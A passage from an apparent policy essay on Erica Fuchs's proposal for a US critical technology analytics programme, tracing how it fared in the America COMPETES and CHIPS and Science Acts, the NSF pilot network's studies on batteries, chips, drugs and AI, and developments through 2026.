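Other choices involve conflicting goals. Rules that favour domestic batteries, for example, tend to make electric cars more expensive and slow the fall in emissions. Congress faced this conflict in August 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act tied tax credits for electric cars to the origin of their batteries and minerals. Many models failed to qualify.

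### What the programme would do

No federal agency was responsible for comparing all these effects. The Energy Department could study the batteries, the Defense Department the risk to military supplies and the Labor Department the jobs, but each would focus on its own mission. Fuchs asked Congress to fill the gap with a programme of critical technology analytics, which would use data, engineering knowledge and social science to judge which technologies mattered and what different policies would achieve.

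Fuchs set out the idea at greater length in September 2022 in *Building the Analytic Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy*, a proposal for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. She proposed that the programme concentrate on decisions that no single agency or private firm could handle because they cut across security, prosperity and social welfare.

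In her closing remarks to the Senate, Fuchs said the programme would track capabilities at home and abroad, estimate the value of innovations that could change the country's dependence on others, and look for policies that served several missions. For the chip shortage, it might begin by identifying which chips were scarce and which factories could make them. It would then estimate what a common platform would cost and save, and check whether a design that suited carmakers would also suit the Defense Department.

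This work would require an unusual organisation. It would have to look ahead, because a study begun after a shortage would arrive too late. It would also have to consider several missions together and combine technical knowledge with economics and other social sciences. Fuchs wanted outside experts to rotate through the programme, with battery chemists brought in for one problem and specialists in medical supply for the next. Its analysts would need close contact with decision-makers. *Analytics to Inform Critical Technology Strategy*, Fuchs's slides from December 2024, described an assessment function that programme managers would run and that would serve both Congress and the executive branch.

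Machine learning would help with the first job, since no staff could read every company website, patent and product listing by hand. Fuchs gave the example of her group's search for mask makers. Within two weeks, automated analysis of public text had revealed much more domestic capacity than the government had known about. But when the researchers later checked the most likely firms by hand, they could confirm only about a quarter of them. Software can greatly narrow the search, but a programme that relied on it alone might badly overestimate what the country could produce.

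Public text is also a poor guide to some technologies. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a later pilot of Fuchs's idea, concluded that the data needed for timely policy on fast-moving technologies such as AI were lacking, and that the government would have to work with private companies to create them.

The staffing was again modelled on DARPA. Temporary programme managers would commission studies from outside teams, much as DARPA's managers commission research. The results would be harder to judge than DARPA's, however. A DARPA manager can often test whether a device works, but an analyst's warning of a shortage may prompt the government to prevent it, and the warning will then look wrong.

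The 2022 programme was smaller and cheaper than the strategy agency Fuchs had proposed the year before, because it would inform decisions and leave the large investments to others. That perhaps made it easier to defend to someone like Toomey, who distrusted government direction of the economy. The programme would also let the government develop its methods before relying on them to invest billions of dollars.

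### Comparing lives, jobs and security

Fuchs told the senators that the government would need a "cross-mission valuation" combining defence, health, labour, equity and commercial interests to decide which supply chains to track before a crisis. The most basic doubt about the programme is whether anyone can add up such different interests.

Agencies already make some comparisons of this kind. When the Department of Transportation evaluates a safety rule, it counts each death the rule would prevent as a benefit worth roughly $12 million, a figure based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk. Economists can also estimate the wages workers lose when a plant closes. National security has no comparable figure, partly because its value depends on how likely a war is and what a rival would do.

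The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment found that equity spans several fields of study. Bias in algorithms, access to energy and inequalities in health each require their own experts, so including equity in every analysis takes resources.

Fuchs's emphasis on win-wins avoids part of the problem. If one policy is better than another for security, jobs and the climate, the government can choose it without deciding how many jobs a given gain in security is worth. Analysts would be useful if they found even a few such policies, which agencies that look only at their own missions may well overlook.

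This doesn't help with choosing what to track. Suppose officials can track only fifty supply chains and have one place left, for either an ingredient in a common antibiotic or a magnet in a fighter jet. Neither choice is a win-win, so the officials have to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm. Analysts could try a range of weights and see whether the answer changed. If the antibiotic stayed on the list under any weighting that a reasonable legislator might accept, nobody would need to agree on the exact weights. If the answer did change, the choice would be political, and reporting a single score would hide that.

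Fuchs had partly answered this in 2021, when she wrote that analysts should show legislators the trade-offs between aims. Showing the trade-offs seems better than combining the aims into a single value, because voters can hold legislators responsible for the choice. But this approach requires the programme to publish its assumptions, including those that lead to unwelcome results.

### Existing bodies and the power to act

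The government already had people who studied technology across several missions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019. The White House had the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the National Academies regularly brought together outside experts, as they had for the study Fuchs co-chaired.

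Fuchs's main argument against relying on the mission agencies does not apply to these bodies, since none of them serves a single mission such as defence or health. The argument about staffing is more relevant. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, drawing on her earlier work, listed several obstacles to building this capability: the analytical tools were poorly defined, universities gave little recognition to work across disciplines, and individual agencies struggled to recruit the people they needed. A programme with its own funding and rotating posts might solve the recruitment problem, but it would not necessarily make universities more willing to promote an economist who had spent two years studying battery supply chains.

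Each existing body also has limits. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, mostly on studies that committees request or laws require, while Fuchs wanted a programme that the executive branch could use as well. The White House office changes with each president. The National Academies often take more than a year over a study, which is too long during a shortage. These are good reasons for a new programme, but they don't show that it must be a separate organisation. Congress could expand the accountability office's team and give it better data, which would probably be quicker than creating a new organisation.

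Rotating experts may also have conflicts of interest. Someone on leave from a chip company would know a lot about chips, but might benefit if the programme ranked chips highly. Academics can have similar interests in their own fields. The programme would need rules on disclosure and outside review, and enough permanent staff to remember what earlier teams had learned.

Fuchs's 2022 plan is less clear about who would act on the results. The agency she proposed in 2021 would have had its own money to follow up its analysts' findings. Without such money, the programme would depend on persuading others to act. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment later advised such a programme to build connections among experts and with policymakers and the wider public.

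Congress could go further by requiring agencies to respond to the programme's findings, or by asking for an analysis before it approved a large technology investment. Carnegie Mellon reported that the House had added a provision for an analytics capability to the America COMPETES Act after Fuchs's 2021 testimony. She hoped the negotiators would create such a programme in the final law. Even if a study made a convincing case for common chip platforms, the Defense, Commerce and Transportation departments would still have to decide which of them should pay.

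## What Congress enacted and what became of her proposal

In February 2022, the House passed a version of the analytics programme Fuchs wanted, but the final CHIPS and Science Act left it out. The Act instead gave parts of the job to the NSF and the White House, and the NSF then paid for a one-year trial that Fuchs led.

### The analytics programme in the House bill

The provision began as an amendment from Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, to a House bill on regional technology hubs. The House Science Committee accepted it by voice vote on 27 July 2021, seven weeks after Fuchs's hearing, according to its report on the bill, *Regional Innovation Act of 2021* (2022).

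*Amendment to H.R. 4588* (Stansbury, 2021) proposed that the Commerce Department collect and analyse data on the technologies that matter most to "national security, economic prosperity, and social welfare". The data would cover production capacity at home and abroad, transactions between firms in a supply chain, and the skills that different industries need. The department would have $100 million over five years and access to other agencies' data, subject to existing legal limits.

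This would have met much of Fuchs's request for situational awareness. But the department could only "request" information from companies, and the text set no penalty for refusing. It did not provide for rotating outside experts or for anyone to weigh one agency's aims against another's. At $20 million a year, it was also far smaller than the $3.5 billion strategy agency Fuchs had described in 2021.

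Carnegie Mellon University linked the provision to Fuchs but wrote only that it followed her testimony. Some evidence suggests a closer connection. The committee listed her hearing among three it had used to develop or consider the bill. Its report also repeated an argument her group had made in 2020, that the Annual Survey of Manufactures was little help in tracking supply chains during a fast-moving crisis such as the pandemic.

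None of this proves that the testimony caused the amendment. House rules require committees to list relevant hearings, and the list covered the whole bill, most of which dealt with regional hubs and clean energy. Stansbury did not join the House until a few days after Fuchs testified. Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, had appeared at another of the three hearings, so the university had more than one way to reach the committee. Fuchs's ideas probably influenced the text, but they could have done so through her essay or conversations with staff as easily as through the hearing.

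The House passed the provision on 4 February 2022 as part of the America COMPETES Act. The Senate's bill, USICA, had no similar provision, as the law firm Akin Gump noted that month in its comparison of the two bills, *Funding for Scientific Research and Development and Workforce Development Side-by-Side* (2022).

The absence of Fuchs's proposal from the final Act was unusual, because the vast majority of the two bills' science provisions survived, according to a report the lobbying firm Lewis-Burke gave its clients. The national science strategy and a regional clean energy programme were also only in the House bill, and both became law, so the lack of a Senate counterpart does not fully explain the omission. Cost does not fully explain it either, since the House had planned to spend $250 million on the clean energy programme.

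### What became law

The Act and related laws covered some of what Fuchs had asked for, usually in a different form and often because someone else had proposed it.

| Fuchs's request | Nearest measure in law | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A critical technology analytics programme | A yearly review of challenges and technologies by the NSF's new directorate | Rival House, Senate and White House plans for the directorate |
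| An agency for national technology strategy | A White House strategy and review every four years | Frank Lucas's 2020 bill, then Waltz's in 2021 |
| A national foundry to test new computing devices | A national semiconductor centre for research and prototyping | A defence law of January 2021 |
| Common design platforms for chips | $2 billion for factories making older kinds of chip | Michigan's senators, for carmakers |
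| Infrastructure that would rebuild manufacturing skills | The separate infrastructure law of November 2021 | The White House and a bipartisan group of senators |

What Congress enacted matches her proposal least closely on chips. Funding for older kinds of chips adds capacity, but it does not make a design easier to move between factories.

The NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) also came from several proposals. In July 2021, COSSA (2021), an association that lobbies for social science research, compared House, Senate and White House proposals for a new directorate, each with its own name. The NSF used the White House's name when it set up TIP in March 2022, before Congress had finished the law.

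The Act told TIP to support research in key technologies and help turn the results into products. It also had to keep a list of up to five national challenges and up to ten key technology areas, review the list every year, and evaluate how the challenges and technologies relate to each other. Congress supplied the first version itself. The challenges were national security, manufacturing productivity, workforce skills, climate change and unequal access to opportunity. The technologies were:

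- artificial intelligence and machine learning
- advanced computing and semiconductors
- quantum technology
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- disaster prevention
- advanced communications
- biotechnology and medical technology
- data management and cybersecurity
- advanced energy
- advanced materials

The duty to relate technologies to challenges is the part of the Act closest to Fuchs's analytics. It concerns what a technology is for, and the five challenges cross agency boundaries. But Congress chose the ten technology areas before anyone had done the analysis, and they closely follow the list in the Senate's bill. They are also so broad that an official could put almost any project under "advanced materials", and the list does not identify specific shortages, such as the lack of elastic at mask factories.

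The national strategy came from Republicans on the House science committee. At a hearing in February 2023, Lucas, by then the committee's chairman, traced it to a bill he had introduced in 2020 (House Science Committee, *The United States, China, and the Fight for Global Leadership*, 2023). Waltz's version, which he had announced at Fuchs's 2021 hearing, went through the committee on the same day as Stansbury's amendment. The Act requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a strategy and review the country's whole research system every four years.

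Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, made an argument very close to Fuchs's for the 2023 hearing, writing that the science agencies excelled at their individual missions and that a unifying vision would make them more than the sum of their parts. But Fuchs had wanted an organisation with its own analysts and money to pursue such a vision, while the Act required only documents. A White House office can set priorities in a strategy, but it still has to persuade departments to spend their budgets accordingly.

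Fuchs contributed least to the regional hubs. President Biden had proposed them before she testified, and she had doubted that regional research money would bring jobs quickly. The House wanted at least 10 hubs and $6.9 billion, and the Senate wanted 20 and $10 billion. The final Act authorised $10 billion. It also created the Regional Innovation Engines, a similar programme at the NSF, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regional Innovation* records.

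The House's text addressed some of her worries. Each group applying to become a hub had to include a labour or training organisation, and it could spend its grant on training workers. But the infrastructure the grant could pay for was mostly buildings and their connections to roads, water and broadband, whereas Fuchs had meant larger projects, such as new electric grids.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in separate laws. It provided far less for the hubs than the $10 billion it had authorised. By July 2024 the Commerce Department had named 31 hubs and awarded about $504 million to 12 of them.

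### The pilot network

TIP was required to assess technologies but had no established method for doing so. In autumn 2022 it began funding the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, which Fuchs directed. The year-long pilot cost nearly $4 million, according to the NSF's *New report identifies pathways to strengthen U.S. competitiveness in key technology areas*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for workshops and meetings.

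The record connects Fuchs much more directly to the pilot network than to the Act. *Turning a Policy Idea into a Pilot Project*, a podcast from Issues in Science and Technology, traced the network to her 2021 essay. In Federal News Network's *A call for disruptive change in how the government assesses technology*, Fuchs described the network as following from her years of testimony and the Act's new mandates.

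Fuchs led the network with James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Another 18 scholars took part, including economists, engineers and a specialist in how people judge risk. Several were her colleagues or former students, among them Hassan Khan, whose experience at the Mississippi solar factory she had described to the House.

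The members carried out five demonstration studies, which the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment collected in *Securing America's Future* in October 2023. One study, on global competitiveness, used language models and other software to analyse scientific papers. It found that China had the largest share of "disruptive" papers, which start a new line of research in their field. Many American officials had assumed that China published more but that the United States was still more original. The researchers warned that these were early measures that experts in each field needed to check. They also found that both countries would produce substantially less science if they stopped collaborating.

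The battery study tested one of Fuchs's examples from the Senate by simulating disruptions to lithium and cobalt supplies in 2030. It found that they could do about as much damage as the recent chip shortage. Nearly a million American households would be unable to buy a new vehicle, and car buyers would lose about $24 billion in value. Using cobalt-free batteries in most electric cars greatly reduced the harm from a cobalt shock. This result supports her interest in such batteries, but it also supports using a chemistry that factories were already producing, which is a less ambitious policy than inventing a new one.

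The semiconductor study recommended more money for beyond-CMOS devices than the Act had provided, and more training in regions that were getting new chip plants. Fuchs had also recommended more money for beyond-CMOS devices in 2021. The drug study, which covered generic medicines, recommended changing how the government approves new manufacturing methods. It also found that analysts had too little access to data on where particular drugs and their ingredients came from.

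The five studies are good evidence that a small team can produce useful analysis within a year, but weaker evidence for Fuchs's larger idea. Each study listed the national goals it had measured, and all of them were economic or social. The pilot therefore did not test how to weigh security against jobs, which is probably the hardest part of her proposal.

### The AI study

The AI study examined who was inventing and using AI and what happened to them afterwards. Separate teams used different data, and the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Artificial Intelligence* presented their results side by side.

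Economists at Carnegie Mellon trained software to score how closely each American patent concerned AI. They then matched the patents to the Census Bureau's confidential records of the firms that owned them, so they could compare firms that invented AI with firms that didn't, and follow a single firm as it patented more.

AI invention was associated with 15–27% more output per employee and 10–23% more value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, was 6–8% higher. Employment grew as well.

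The researchers said they could not confirm that AI caused these gains. Following the same firms over time removes the effect of differences that never change, such as consistently good management. But a new product could still have both made a firm grow and given it the money to hire AI researchers. The growth in jobs may also have come partly at the expense of rivals, and the researchers could not tell from the data which kinds of job grew or shrank. Fuchs had told Congress that which jobs grew or shrank mattered a great deal, especially for people without degrees.

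A Stanford team worked with the Census Bureau on a 2018 survey of more than 850,000 firms to study those that use AI, whether or not they invent it. Fewer than 6% used any of the AI technologies in the survey, and use was most common in firms with more than 5,000 employees and in a few large cities. Firms that used AI tended to grow more afterward, and those that advertised more AI jobs also advertised more non-AI jobs.

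CSET identified 54 occupations with skills relevant to designing or deploying AI, and found that they made up about 9% of American employment in 2019. The definition included non-technical roles, so the figure is closer to the share of workers who might contribute to AI work than to the share who were doing it.

Dashun Wang's team at Northwestern University studied AI in science by looking in other fields for the language of AI papers and patents. Some areas of almost every discipline benefited from AI, and papers that used it received more citations. But university courses in 17 disciplines did not teach AI in proportion to its usefulness there, and women and minority scientists benefited less.

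The datasets were more useful together than any one was alone. Patent data go back decades but omit inventions that nobody patents. The survey covers firms that buy AI from others, but it is expensive and had no long history. Job advertisements can show which firms are trying to build their skills. Each team knew its own data well, but someone had to bring the teams together, as Fuchs wanted her programme managers to do.

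Nearly all the American business data dated from 2019 or earlier, before ChatGPT and similar systems reached the public in late 2022. The study is therefore a useful baseline for the period before AI spread widely, but it was already a poor guide to policy when it appeared. The researchers recognised this problem.

They recommended increasing support for graduate study in AI, letting more foreign graduates stay and work, and creating a National AI Research Resource to give academics and start-ups access to computers and data. These may all be sensible, but the study did not estimate what each would cost or achieve. Fuchs had told the House in 2021 that analysis should show what an investment would do before the government made it.

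### The request for a permanent body

The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment asked the government to create a permanent organisation for rapid technology assessment. Its *Conclusions and Future Needs, Gaps, and Challenges* called this an "analytic ARPA", after DARPA. The organisation would support TIP's yearly review and the strategy the White House produces every four years, and answer questions from Congress and the agencies.

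The network's proposal kept Fuchs's temporary programme managers and added two directors above them. A government director would look for questions that crossed departments, and a technical director would look for connections between topics. The two directors and the head of the programme would decide together which topics to start and stop. The network also thought few people had the skills to be good programme managers, and it recommended new courses and fellowships to train them.

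The organisation would have some money of its own, and agencies and members of Congress could pay for part of a study. Sharing the funding is a practical way to make sure somebody wants the answer. But it also gives agencies with money more influence over which questions are studied, and an agency is unlikely to pay for a study that might recommend moving its budget elsewhere. Fuchs had wanted the programme to address problems that no single agency would take on, so its own funds would have to be large enough to cover those.

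The report opened with praise from former officials, executives and university leaders. Some of them were connected to the work, including Jahanian and a co-chair of the network's advisory council. The pilot also could not test whether officials would act on its findings, because it ended when the report came out.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours an active technology policy, also praised it. ITIF hosted the launch on 24 October 2023, and the head of TIP gave the opening remarks, according to ITIF's *Securing Our Future* (2023). Fuchs told the news service Science|Business that the government still lacked the data and analysis to form a national technology strategy, and that the next step would depend on what Congress was willing to fund.

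### From the pilot to late 2026

The Act had authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF for 2024, but Congress provided only about $9 billion. TIP still made the first Regional Innovation Engines awards. In 2023 it had also opened its own programme, Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes, to fund research on how technologies develop and what public investment in them achieves. The programme continued part of the pilot's work, but as research grants from one agency rather than a service for the whole government.

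In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut in early 2026, which left the agency with about as much money as before, far less than the Act had authorized. With that budget, a new assessment body would have had to compete with existing research for funds.

The network seems to have ended with the pilot. Fuchs was still making the case for an assessment programme in December 2024, but in May 2026 the network's home page (National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, *Report released on securing America's future*, 2023) still led with the report from two and a half years earlier.

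It is unclear whether the White House has delivered the strategy and review that the Act requires. In July 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) listed the priorities of the White House science office as American leadership in science and technology, particularly AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Those are reasonable choices, but they give a department no guidance on what to do when a policy that helps one of these technologies harms something else.

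Lawmakers were still asking how the United States compared with its rivals when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that same month called "Measuring What Matters: Science, Standards, and Strategic Competition". In *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Atkinson (2026) said that events had disproved the old belief that China could not innovate, and called for bold reforms to the American research system. Walter Copan, a former director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, told the subcommittee that, by many recognised measures, China had overtaken the United States in most critical technology fields (Copan, 2026).

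The pilot's 2023 study of scientific papers had similar findings. But the network had warned that papers and patents are much easier to count than factories, and that the data needed to track global production did not exist. A country can lead in battery research and still depend on a rival for batteries, or fall behind in published research while its companies make the best products. The programme the House approved in 2022 would have collected some of the missing production data.
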